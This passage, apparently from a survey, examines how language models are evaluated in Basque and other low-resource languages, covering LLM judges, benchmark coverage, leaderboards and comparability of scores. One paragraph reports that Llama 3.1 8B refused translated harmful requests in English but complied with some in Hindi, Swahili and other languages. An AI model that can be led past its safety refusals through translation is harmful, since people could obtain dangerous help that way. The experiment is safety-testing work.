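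The gap between 0.33 and 0.43 is small, and the second figure is based on only 44 shared items, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The difference in ties is harder to dismiss, especially as the prompt allowed them. GPT-5 split the extra verdicts evenly here, but a judge that has to find a winner may rely on length or tone, which could make one system falsely appear better in another comparison. Arana and colleagues concluded that such judges are promising for Basque but not yet usable without human evaluation.

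*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) tests judges on general questions and answers in English, Spanish and Basque. No suitable Basque test existed, so the researchers used Latxa to translate two English ones, RECON and FLASK. RECON has 500 items, and GPT-4o wrote each answer to deserve a particular score, which counts as the correct one. FLASK has 2,000 items, and three people scored each answer. Professional translators corrected the RECON translations but not the FLASK ones.

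GPT-5.2's scores correlated with the RECON scores at 0.844 in English and 0.700 in Basque. On FLASK, the correlations were 0.684 and 0.606. These are correlations over individual answers, so they aren't comparable with BASSE's. Averaging over many summaries cancels out much of the noise, so a judge can rank systems adequately and still score individual answers unreliably.

The results also don't show whether a judge can tell good Basque from bad. The people who scored FLASK read the answers in English, so their scores stay the same even if the Basque translation is clumsy or ungrammatical, and a judge that rightly marks down the bad Basque agrees with them less. Both tests therefore measure how well a judge can follow the content of a Basque answer.

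Zubiaga and colleagues also trained their own judges on 100,000 graded examples machine-translated from English. On RECON in Basque, the trained Latxa models scored 0.805 with 8 billion parameters and 0.828 with 70 billion, both above GPT-5.2. These scores suggest that a small open-weight judge could be a practical option for a university group, but the training examples came from the same kind of procedure as RECON. On FLASK, training lowered the larger model's Basque correlation from 0.424 to 0.336, well below GPT-5.2's, and raised the smaller model's only from 0.213 to 0.308.

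Judges did better on RECON when the rubric stayed in English and only the question and answer were in Basque, which supports the choice Barnes and colleagues made. A team therefore doesn't need to translate its rubrics and can spend the money on ratings instead.

### Languages with less text than Basque

Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, builds words from chains of endings as Basque does, but has much less digital text. For *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) collected an open web corpus of 46.9 million Bashkir tokens and had native speakers and LLM judges rate text by several adapted models. The judges' scores had correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 with the speakers' for grammar and coherence, but only 0.16 for the correctness of the language, which is too low to distinguish from chance. The judges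 were therefore weakest on the criterion that most depends on knowing Bashkir, as the circularity argument predicts. Arabov and Khaybullina conclude that native speakers remain necessary.

A judge can also score everything too high or too low. The survey cites work by Hada and colleagues in which GPT-4 graded text in nine languages and tended to give higher scores than people did when the human raters disagreed. They found the bias strongest in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin script. All nine languages were in the two best-resourced of Joshi's classes, though, so this is weak evidence about a language like Santali.

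Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, isolated the effect of language on judges' scores by giving LLM judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Average scores from four judges differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale depending on the language. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish got some of the lowest. Two newer judges showed the same pattern. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scored languages was about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1 mini, and for Qwen3 32B it was 0.7 on one set of questions and 1.3 on another.

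Zhou and colleagues suspected that a judge scores more leniently when it is unsure what good writing looks like in a language. Scores rose with the models' uncertainty about the text, but language still affected scores after they controlled for uncertainty, so uncertainty is only part of the cause.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual check on a judge, can't detect this leniency. It is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer that people prefer. If a judge adds half a point to every Basque answer, its preferences don't change, and neither does a rank correlation. GPT-4o's 0.909 in BASSE therefore shows that it orders Basque systems much as people do, but a 4 from GPT-4o may not indicate the same quality as a 4 from a Basque linguist.

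Language-model judges aren't always generous either. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language-tutoring systems, GPT-5.2 and native speakers rated 100 samples of answers across ten African languages. The speakers gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 on most criteria, with the largest gaps in teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. Both findings can be true, since Zhou and colleagues compared each judge's scores across languages, while the African study compared a judge's scores with people's. But together they rule out a simple fix, such as subtracting half a point from every score in a low-resource language.

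### Agreement across 25 languages

A judge should reach the same verdict on the same answer in any language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five models on five tasks, including summarisation, in a total of 25 languages. They gave each judge a correct answer in several languages and asked for a yes-or-no verdict or a grade. They treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The average kappa was about 0.3.

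Agreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages was lowest for low-resource languages. In one comparison on mathematics questions, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002, no better than chance. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages. Asking the judge to explain its verdict improved consistency a little.

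The figure of 0.3 measures a judge's agreement with itself across languages, without human raters, and it exaggerates the inconsistency in some tasks. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 per cent of the correct answers in a reading test, so its verdicts were nearly always the same. Kappa was still only 0.14, for the same reason that alpha was low for Spanish fluency in BASSE. Llama 3.3's result on mathematics is worse, because it accepted only 64 per cent of answers, all of them correct, and kappa was 0.10.

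A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested one judge on six multilingual datasets. The judge was most consistent on exam questions, with a kappa of 0.55, but it was right only 56 per cent of the time. On a story-completion task, it was right 74 per cent of the time with a kappa of 0.24.

Pairwise judging has another problem when the two answers are in different languages. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), some models, such as Aya Expanse, almost always preferred the English answer, while others almost always preferred the answer in the other language.

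### How often researchers check the judge

The survey searched the titles and abstracts of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, as it stood in November 2025. It found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, of which only 49 also mentioned low-resource or multilingual work. The researchers read these 49 and kept the 33 in which a model graded text in such a setting. The search would have missed a paper that named only its language, such as "Basque", so the true number is probably higher.

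Of the 33 papers, 26 used a model from OpenAI's GPT family as a judge, and ten of those used only GPT models. Twenty-three compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, but sometimes not in the languages where the check was most needed. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where the risk of failure was lowest.

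Eight papers made no such comparison at all. By the survey's count, three of the eight graded low-resource languages:

- a study of Nepali text used GPT-4o as its only judge and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage;
- a study in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, treated the judge's preferences as the correct answers;
- a study of Yoruba question answering used three closed models as judges, and no person checked their scores.

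The count depends on whether Basque is considered low-resource. The survey treats Joshi's classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, so Basque, in class 4, counts as high-resource. Three more of the eight unchecked papers described Basque as low-resource, and including them raises the count from three to six. All three used JudgeLM, an open model trained to grade, on replies to hate speech in Basque and other languages. None of the 33 papers that graded Basque compared its judge with Basque speakers. BASSE later showed that other open judges did badly on most criteria.

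### When a judge is worth using

There is a good case for using a strong closed model to rank systems in Basque. GPT-4o followed human opinion more closely than any metric did on four of five criteria, and its successors, including models newer than GPT-5.2, are probably better at Basque. A team choosing between 20 versions of a summariser would be better off with such a judge than with ROUGE scores computed against subheads.

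The case for using language models as judges is much weaker when the task is to decide whether a particular answer is good enough, report an absolute score, or grade the quality of the language itself. It is weaker still for languages with less text. For most of the world's languages, the Bashkir results are a better guide than the Basque ones, and even Bashkir has a corpus of millions of tokens.

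A score from an LLM judge looks the same whether or not anybody has checked it, so readers may not know to doubt it. This weakens the argument, made by some researchers, that a doubtful score is better than none. Two papers found in the survey's search avoided LLM judges, one because models favour their own output and the other because judges are unreliable in low-resource languages.

The survey ends with a checklist for researchers and reviewers. Its main recommendations are:

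- compare the judge with human ratings in every language it grades, at least on a small sample, and report the statistical uncertainty for each language;
- state who the human raters were, how well they know the language or dialect, and what they know of the subject;
- use several judges instead of one;
- keep conventional metrics alongside the judge where references exist, and use the judge alone only if nothing else works as well;
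- test knowledge of the culture separately from knowledge of the language.

The evidence supports the first recommendation most strongly, because a judge's reliability in English or even Spanish is a poor predictor of its reliability in Basque. Conventional metrics have a more modest use: one that takes little compute, such as chrF, can catch an answer in the wrong language variety that a lenient judge might accept.

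Using several judges is a partial remedy. When Fu and Liu took a majority vote among three open models, the yes-or-no verdicts were more consistent than the worst model's on four of the five tasks, but more consistent than the best model's on only two. Voting protects a team that doesn't know which judge is bad, but it can't supply knowledge of the language that none of the judges have.

The first recommendation still requires human raters, though far fewer than would be needed without a judge. Rating a sample takes days, while rating every output of every system may be impossible. Part of this work is done for Basque, since anyone can run a new judge on BASSE and compare its scores with the published human ratings. However, those ratings cover news summaries written by models from 2024, and they have been public since 2025, so they may be in a newer judge's training data.

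## Which languages and AI systems get tested

Most combinations of language and AI system have never been tested. A reader can look up how well a given model summarises Basque only if somebody has made a Basque summarisation test, the model handles Basque well enough to give an answer worth scoring, the testing software can run the model, and whoever ran the test, often the model's own developer, chose to publish the result.

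Most languages are excluded at the first condition because they have no test. Basque has many tests, so it shows how much the other three conditions can still exclude from evaluation.

### Languages with a test

In October 2026, Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 benchmarks and 242 datasets and found 219 languages in them, about 3 per cent of the world's total. The audit counts a dataset whether or not anybody has run a current model on it, so the figures don't show how often researchers use these tests.

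Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in 19 or more datasets. Many other languages appear in only one, but the audit's figures for how many are inconsistent. It reports 48 languages and a share of 36 or 37 per cent, but 48 of 219 is 22 per cent, and 36 per cent would be about 79 languages. Either the count or the share could be correct. A faulty dataset in any of these languages would go unnoticed because there is no second one to compare it with.

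Low-resource languages make up most of the 219 languages but have tests for fewer kinds of task. Classes 0 and 1 of Joshi's scheme account for 65 per cent of the languages, and class 5 for only 5 per cent. The audit sorted the tests into 15 kinds of task, such as translation, mathematics and coding. The ten languages in class 5 have tests for a median of 14 kinds, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests for one to three. (Joshi and colleagues put seven languages in class 5, so the audit may count some varieties separately.)

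Languages in class 0 are mostly tested on the same few tasks. Translation makes up 29 per cent of all instances, and classification, such as telling a positive film review from a negative one, makes up 25 per cent. Coding, safety and following instructions account for about 1 per cent each. So a developer may know how well a model translates sentences into a language but have no evidence of how it responds when somebody writes to it in that language asking for help with a form.

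Only four of the 51 benchmarks are devoted to safety, testing whether a model refuses harmful requests and avoids abusive language. Safety tests make up 7 per cent of instances in class 5 and 9 per cent in class 4, which includes Basque. Uppadhyay and colleagues put the total at roughly 25 safety instances across all datasets, which looks too low because 7 per cent of the audit's 360 class 5 instances is already 25. The figure for class 0 is more plausible, since 1 per cent of its 178 instances is about two.

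The audit's regional counts also need some caution. Sub-Saharan Africa has 62 of the languages, Europe 45 and South Asia 43, while the Americas have 14 and Oceania, with more than 1,400 living languages, has two. But about fifteen of the 51 benchmarks cover only languages of the Indian subcontinent, and the team works at Microsoft Research India, so its search may have been more thorough there. The list includes IberoBench, a suite for the languages of the Iberian Peninsula, but has no separate entries for the Latxa exams or BASSE. A language whose researchers publish tests one at a time could therefore look worse covered than it is. Still, the audit is unlikely to have missed hundreds of benchmarks for Oceania, so the broad pattern should hold.

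Sometimes a language is left out of an evaluation because of its legal status. OpenGPTX's *European LLM Leaderboard*, an online ranking, covers 21 European languages and lists Irish, Maltese and Croatian as missing. Together these are the 24 official languages of the European Union. Basque is official only in parts of Spain, so it is absent from both the ranking and the list of missing languages.

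### The Basque tests on La Leaderboard

La Leaderboard, the public ranking for Spanish and the other official languages of Spain, is a better source of Basque results. In February 2025 it had results for 50 models on 66 datasets: 22 in Spanish, 18 in Catalan, 17 in Basque and 9 in Galician. Basque had almost as many tests as Catalan, which has several times as many speakers.

| Kind of task | Basque datasets |
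|---|---|
| Question answering | 6 |
| Natural language inference | 5 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 2 |
| Reading comprehension | 2 |
| Mathematics | 1 |
| Text classification | 1 |
| Summarisation | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 0 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0 |
| Stereotypes | 0 |

Most of these tasks require a model to choose an answer or a label, and the mathematics test requires a number. A test of replies to hate speech in Basque had not yet been run. The 17 datasets could therefore show a good deal about what a model knows and understands in Basque, but very little about whether it can write a decent paragraph. Grandury and colleagues relied on donated datasets for most of the ranking, and there was no Basque summarisation test to donate until BASSE appeared later that year.

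### Models that can't use the language

Basque makes up barely 0.03 per cent of Common Crawl, according to *Merge and Conquer* (2026), a study of adapting general models to four Iberian languages. A training set of 10 trillion tokens with the same mix of languages would contain about 3 billion tokens of Basque.

Some models fail so badly that their scores are not very informative. In *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), a benchmark for Burmese, Mistral Small 3.1 scored 0.00 on four of the eight measures. Sailor2, a model for South-East Asian languages, scored 0.00 on five. Gemma 3, which is only slightly larger, scored between 13 and 79. A zero could mean that the model did no better than guessing, never answered in the required format, or replied in another language, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

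Researchers who expect a model to fail in this way can leave it out, which saves money but makes the published results look better than those of the field as a whole. Reporting the scores of zero is more useful to anyone choosing a system. Barnes and colleagues likewise kept the summaries that models wrote in the wrong language.

The same condition can also exclude a model that knows the language well. All five summarisers in BASSE are general-purpose models, and none is a Basque one, probably because of timing. HiTZ, the language technology centre at the University of the Basque Country, develops the Basque model Latxa. The first Latxa models, from 2024, had no training in following instructions, which a model needs before anyone can ask it for a summary. HiTZ's *Annual Report 2025* dates the conversational version to 2025.

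### What the testing software can run

Grandury and colleagues ran their tests with a modified copy of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI. OpenGPTX also uses a modified copy, and Bengoetxea and colleagues used the original to test physical common sense. The program saves teams from writing their own testing code, so its conventions influence many published scores.

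One convention concerns multiple-choice questions, which make up 59 per cent of La Leaderboard's tasks. The program doesn't ask the model to write an answer. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so the program can supply the question followed by each option in turn and read off how probable the model finds it. For a question q and an option made of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₖ, the score is

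log p(t₁ | q) + log p(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log p(tₖ | q, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Suppose option A has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two tokens of option B get 0.6 and 0.1. Multiplied together, these give 0.2 for A and 0.06 for B, so the program records A. (Adding logarithms gives the same order as multiplying probabilities.)

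This method works only if the tester can see the probabilities a model assigns to text the tester supplies. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return the text the model writes, sometimes with probabilities for a few likely tokens, so the unmodified method usually can't be used on those models.

All 50 models on La Leaderboard are open-weight. Grandury and colleagues attribute this to their focus on models the wider community can use, not to the scoring method, and they list closed models and larger open ones as future work.

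Scoring by probability makes it inconvenient to include closed models but doesn't rule them out, because testers can also ask a model to write the letter of its answer. Etxaniz and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on Basque exams in 2024, and found that Latxa beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on every dataset they tried.

Tests that require written answers measure something different, however, and the results can differ greatly. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model trained to follow instructions, averaged 50.3 on La Leaderboard's Basque tasks. That was the third-highest Basque average among the 19 models in the main results table, four points below the 9-billion-parameter version. Orai, another Basque language-technology centre, gave both models 100 instructions in Basque. According to the model card *Gemma Kimu 9b it*, the larger model scored 57 and the smaller one 7. The smaller model scored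 71 in English, so it could follow instructions in a language it knew.

Part of the explanation is that guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test. Grandury and colleagues analysed uncorrected scores, but the public ranking adjusts them for chance:

corrected score = (raw score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

where n is the number of options. A raw score of 50 per cent becomes 33 on a test with four options and 0 on a test with two. An average near 50 across a mixture of tests may therefore reflect much less knowledge than it seems to. The rest of the gap probably comes from the difference between recognising the better of several Basque answers and composing one. Someone who picked a chatbot by the Basque column of that table could have ended up with a model that barely responds in Basque.

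Model size is a separate obstacle. Most of the 50 models on La Leaderboard have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Testing them all took about 661 hours on two high-end processors, and tasks that require longer output, such as summarisation, use the most energy. Larger models need more time and energy. The Latxa model that Grandury and colleagues discuss has 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the largest Latxa model. They rank it first in Basque reasoning in one passage and second in another.

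Several Basque comparisons made since then also leave out closed models. Bengoetxea and colleagues tested eight models in February 2026, all open-weight. *Merge and Conquer* used Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both also open-weight. Recent Basque research has used the newest closed models more often as judges than as models to be tested. For example, the studies by Arana, Zubiaga and their colleagues used GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 as judges.

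Research in Catalan shows that open and closed models can be ranked together. In July 2026 the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat reported that Softcatalà, an association that promotes Catalan in software, had evaluated 19 models in the language. Neither GPT nor Claude came out best, according to the report's headline (Noguera Martínez, 2026, *Ni GPT ni Claude*). Softcatalà recommended a free model that people can run privately at home. A ranking without closed models could not have supported that advice, because many readers would already have been using a closed model and could not have compared it with the recommended one.

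### What developers publish

Developers choose which test results to publish with a new model. Uppadhyay and colleagues read the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 open-weight and eight closed. For eight of the 23 releases (35 per cent), developers reported no multilingual dataset.

The other releases seldom reported results on the same datasets. The three most common were INCLUDE (the set of local exams), FLORES-200 (a translation test) and MGSM (a set of translated mathematics problems), each appearing in only four of the 23 releases. Almost none of the releases included natively written tests such as AfroBench and IrokoBench, both for African languages. So even the releases that report multilingual results are hard to compare, and they provide little evidence about the languages with the best local tests.

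Developers listed the languages tested for 11 of the 15 open-weight releases, but for only one of the eight closed ones. They gave the mix of languages in the training data for 60 per cent of the open releases and none of the closed ones. Uppadhyay and colleagues also found little evidence to check for some models whose developers do serve many languages. Sarvam, for example, was trained on 22 Indian languages, but its developer's results seem to rest on one new dataset, scored by an LLM judge.

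A company may test its models in forty languages and publish results for only two. The audit can't detect this, so a low count doesn't prove negligence. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, openly call it "very English centric", which is more useful to a Basque speaker than saying nothing. Users can't tell whether an unpublished score is excellent or terrible, but a company has more reason to publish an excellent one.

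Safety results are rarer still. Only four of the 23 releases reported safety tests in several languages: Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests.

English results are a poor substitute for tests in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model. The researchers gave the model 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English safety test, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. They set aside the 25 requests about copyrighted text, which turned out to measure the model's ability rather than its safety, leaving 75. The model complied with none of these in English but with some in each of the other languages, mostly where the request came with a passage of context.

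The experiment is small, and zero out of 75 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 per cent. The model dates from 2024. The researchers checked for translation errors by keeping only requests that two translation systems rendered similarly, and the rates moved by at most 2.4 points. They did not check whether their automatic classifier recognised harmful answers equally well in each language, so the exact rates are uncertain. The direction is more trustworthy because it was the same in all five languages, including Hindi, one of the most tested languages in the audit.

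The experiment took two hours on one laptop, so cost can't be the only reason so few developers publish such results, at least for a rough check that relies on machine translation. A careful safety test would cost much more, because native speakers would have to review the requests and answers, and someone would have to add requests that are harmful in one country but meaningless in another. Developers may soon face more pressure to do this work. One of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, from the India AI Impact Summit, concerns evaluation in more languages and contexts.

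### Basque models in 2026

Most current results for Basque models come from the models' developers. HiTZ has more than 100 members and had a budget of €4.61 million in 2025, which helps explain why Basque has so many tests for a language of its size. In 2026 it adapted Qwen3.5 4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by training it further on Basque, Catalan and Galician. The adapted model's download page, *Latxa Qwen3.5 4B*, lists scores on 16 Basque tasks. The average rose from 58.7 before the adaptation to 71.4 after it.

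Scores on the four Basque exam sets from 2024 show how far small models have come. The first two columns come from Etxaniz and colleagues, and the last two from HiTZ.

| Test | Latxa 70B (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Qwen3.5 4B | Latxa Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusProficiency | 60.7 | 56.7 | 34.8 | 61.6 |
| EusReading | 50.6 | 75.9 | 61.4 | 73.6 |
| EusTrivia | 62.5 | 73.1 | 46.2 | 62.5 |
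| EusExams | 51.9 | 70.2 | 50.2 | 58.1 |

The new model matches or beats the 2024 Latxa on all four tests with about a seventeenth of the parameters. The two sets of results may not have used identical settings, so a difference of a point or two isn't meaningful, but the gains of 23 points in reading and 6 in the public-sector exams are probably real. The new model scores below GPT-4 Turbo on every test except EusProficiency.

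The choice of tests also affects how useful HiTZ's extra training seems. The training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points on the nine tasks that are Basque versions of English tests, such as MMLU, and by 16.3 points on the seven originally written in Basque. The largest gain, 26.8 points, was on EusProficiency. On BertaQA, a trivia test with separate questions about Basque and world culture, the model gained 22.1 points on Basque topics and 8.5 on the others. A team that tested only on translated questions would have measured about 60% of the average gain on the tests written in Basque.

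None of the 16 tasks covers summarisation or safety. HiTZ says the model is still under development and may carry over the biases and risks of Qwen3.5.

Orai's models, called Kimu, are the other Basque family. Orai started from Google's Gemma 2, trained the base model on about 1.5 billion tokens of Basque and 300 million of English, and then added the difference in weights between Google's base model and its instruction-following version. This let the Basque model follow instructions without a large set of Basque examples. The table shows the results on the 100 instructions, which people translated from English.

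| Model | Basque | English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 71 |
| Kimu 2B | 48 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57 | 86 |
| Kimu 9B | 71 | 82 |

The small model's gain is far too large to be luck. The larger model gained 14 points, but with only 100 instructions the margin of error is about 13 points. It probably improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Both models lost some ability in English. Orai also reports better safety in Basque, so Kimu is one of the few models with any published safety result in the language.

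Neither centre's results include the other's models, so a reader can't tell from them which family is better. In *Which language model performs best in Basque?*, the independent developer xezpeleta (2026) tried to settle this with EvalEU, a public ranking that runs existing tests from HiTZ and Orai on new models as they appear. EvalEU was also partly a response to noticeable improvements in the Basque of general open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma, which raised the question of whether they had caught up with Latxa. The February test by Bengoetxea and colleagues suggests that some had, at least for standard Basque, where Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better than the largest Latxa.

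EvalEU still depends on tests that the two centres made or assembled. The centres have an interest in how their models do, but the risk of bias is reduced because the questions in EusExams and EusProficiency come from public examiners, and anyone can download the tests and run them again. A centre may also stop improving the abilities that its tests don't measure. At its launch in May 2026, EvalEU covered only models that people can run on their own machines. xezpeleta planned to add translation tests and closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later.

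The comparison with closed models matters because many Basques use them. Berria's *Latxa 3*, a short report on the launch of the latest version in November 2026, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the tools already used in the Basque Country and describes Latxa 3 as joining them. By then more than 4,000 people had registered to use the new version, which can look up current information, interpret images and translate into 21 languages. This list of functions doesn't show how well the model performs them.

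Other descriptions of Latxa's level disagree, partly because they refer to different versions and rivals. HiTZ's annual report says that the 2025 version reached the level of GPT models in public evaluations by people. *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque*, a notice from the European supercomputing body EuroHPC JU about a grant of computing time, calls the model close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Those two models date from 2024, and the grant began in February 2026. The notice also says that Latxa needs further development to compete with the best closed models. The project aims to produce a new version with about 70 billion parameters that writes Basque at least as well as those models.

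Aranberri Monasterio (2026), in *Zertarako nahi dugu Latxa?*, is blunter about Latxa 3. She finds it better than the previous version at several kinds of question and apparently at translating long passages, but says that in many tasks it doesn't match the most advanced versions of ChatGPT or Claude. She attributes this to the small amount of Basque text and to the difference in money, staff and computing power between a university centre and Silicon Valley companies. Her judgement is plausible and fits the 2024 results, in which GPT-4 Turbo led on most exams. But it is an essayist's assessment, and neither HiTZ's published table nor EvalEU at its launch compared a Latxa model with a current closed one.

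HiTZ is working on the question. *Naiara Perez Miguel*, published by UEU two days after the launch, is an interview with a HiTZ researcher who also worked on BASSE and was then evaluating Latxa. She thinks creating a system is not enough, and that the team needs to know where it has improved and where it hasn't. *Latxa 3k informazio eguneratua bilatu dezake eta testuak 21 hizkuntzatara itzul ditzake* (Goikoetxea, 2026) reports that HiTZ also urged the public to use Latxa 3, saying that it is good and that their use can improve it.

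Estonian, which has roughly as many speakers as Basque, has a more settled arrangement for testing models. The Institute of the Estonian Language, a public body, runs a ranking of language models called *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* and publishes the models' scores, release dates and makers in files that anyone can download. The institute is independent of the models' makers, so its reputation doesn't depend on which model wins. A Basque equivalent would need a body equally independent of Latxa and Kimu, and a budget for access to closed models each time a new one appears.

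## Whether scores can be compared across languages

An independent ranking would help Basque speakers choose between models, but it would not measure how much quality they lose by using a model in Basque instead of Spanish. A model that scores 80 in Spanish and 70 in Basque may be worse at Basque, or the Basque test may be harder.

Comparing scores across languages raises two separate questions of fairness. *Comparability* is whether a score means the same thing in both languages. *Equal assurance* is whether speakers of both languages have equally good reason to believe that somebody has checked the system. Either can exist without the other. Suppose researchers test a model on the same fifty arithmetic problems in Spanish and Basque, then run a large set of safety tests only in Spanish. The arithmetic scores may be comparable, but Basque speakers have much less assurance. If Basque and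 Galician each had thorough exams written by native speakers on different material, speakers of both would have good assurance, but nobody could compare a 70 in Basque with a 70 in Galician.

### What a comparison requires

A gap between a model's scores in two languages reflects its ability only if the test items, reference answers, scoring method and raters' standards are equivalent in both. According to *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), scores can shift for reasons unrelated to ability, such as translation quality and naturalness, task difficulty, the choice of topic and how well the topic suits the culture.

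Translating one test into many languages is the usual way to get equivalent items. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, checked how well this works with a method from school testing, where examiners have long had to ask whether a translated question is as hard as the original. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

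P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance. If translation raises b by 1, the chance falls to 27 per cent.

Every question may be harder in Swahili because models are worse at Swahili, and a test should detect that. Scores become difficult to compare when some questions get much harder or easier relative to the others, which test designers call *differential item functioning*. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages to align the English scale with the scale for each other language. Then they measured how much the difficulty of each remaining question had changed.

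One study used results from about 100 models on two translated tests. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3 per cent of the questions checked had shifted significantly compared with English. On a 400-question version of Global MMLU, the average was 31.8 per cent. Swahili had the highest share on Global MMLU, at 69 per cent, and tied with Telugu on MGSM at 63 per cent. Averaged over both tests, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

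Shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out, so model rankings hold up better across languages than results on individual questions do. Dhar and colleagues picked half of the questions using results in one language and checked how closely those questions reproduced the full test's ranking of models in another. The median correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. A translated test is therefore a better guide to which model is stronger in Swahili than to how far models' performance in Swahili lags behind their performance in English. The study covered only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and did not include Basque.

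Even when test items are equivalent, scores aren't comparable if the scoring formula favours one language. Researchers sometimes measure how well a model predicts text by averaging its "surprise" per token. Suppose the total surprise for a sentence is 40 in both Spanish and Basque, but the software splits the Spanish version into 20 tokens and the Basque into 25. The averages are 2.0 and 1.6, so the model appears better at Basque. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports that differences in tokenisation, character encoding and spelling bias several common averages of this sort. Comparing total surprise for whole sentences with the same meaning gave more consistent results.

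Whether raters apply the same standards in each language is the hardest condition to check, because few people can rate text equally well in two languages. A language model can grade in many languages, but its standards also vary between them. Zhou and colleagues found that LLM judges gave identical content higher scores in lower-resource languages.

### Basque and Spanish in BASSE

In BASSE, people rated Basque and Spanish summaries by the same five models. The table gives average scores out of 5 across the five criteria. All the models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

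| Source of summary | Basque | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.27 | 4.52 |
| Reka | 4.03 | 4.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.03 | 4.29 |
| Claude 3.5 | 3.95 | 4.10 |
| Command R+ | 3.17 | 4.40 |
| People | 4.75 | 4.68 |

The "Claude" and "Reka" rows each combine results from two versions of the model. Barnes and colleagues used the larger version for the first 15 articles in each language and the smaller one for the other 30.

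Command R+ tied for second place in Spanish and came last in Basque. The table's two open-weight summarisers were Command R+ and Llama. Command R+ was rated 0.11 points higher than Llama in Spanish but 0.86 points lower in Basque, so a Basque newspaper that relied on the Spanish ranking to choose between them would have picked the wrong one.

The main problem was Command R+'s Basque. Its summaries averaged 2.64 for fluency in Basque, compared with 4.94 in Spanish, and 16 of the 180 summaries it was meant to write in Basque were in another language. One of its summaries of the Etxebarri story never mentions that a woman had reported a sexual assault. It dwells on the importance of the residents' response and of respect, and repeats its opening sentence near the end. The raters gave that summary 2.07, compared with 4.60 for a GPT-4o summary of the same article.

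This conclusion doesn't require scores to be comparable across languages, because each ranking uses ratings from only one language. Comparability does matter for the claim that models summarise worse in Basque than in Spanish. The five models averaged 3.89 in Basque and 4.34 in Spanish, but the Basque articles come from *Berria* and the Spanish ones from *El País*, and no article appears in both languages. The *El País* articles have more tokens but slightly fewer sentences, so it isn't obvious which set is harder to summarise.

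Raters scored the human-written summaries almost the same in Basque and Spanish, which suggests that they applied similar standards, at least to good texts. The models scored 0.86 points below the human-written summaries in Basque and 0.34 below them in Spanish, and all five scored lower in Basque. The models were probably worse in Basque, although the size of the gap is uncertain.

Annotator agreement figures are easier to misread. In the final shared round, alpha ranged from 0.44 to 0.72 across the criteria in Basque and from 0.19 to 0.39 in Spanish. Most of the difference probably arises because Spanish ratings cluster near the top of the scale. This effect can be large. With kappa, which also corrects for chance, two raters who agree on 90 per cent of summaries get about 0.88 if they use all five scores equally often, but just below zero if both give a 5 to 95 per cent of the summaries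 and a 4 to the rest.

On factual consistency, though, the Spanish raters gave the same score only about two-thirds of the time, so some of the disagreement there may be real.

### Test questions in the training data

*Contamination* means that a model saw test items during training. If it remembers the answers, its score overstates its ability. Contamination distorts comparisons between languages when it affects one more than another, which can easily happen when an English test has been online for years and its translation is new.

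Contamination can also spread through translation. A model that has memorised an English multiple-choice question may recognise it in Basque and pick the right answer without understanding much of the Basque. The measured gap between the languages could therefore be too large or too small. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models exposed to the English version of a test also got inflated scores on its translations.

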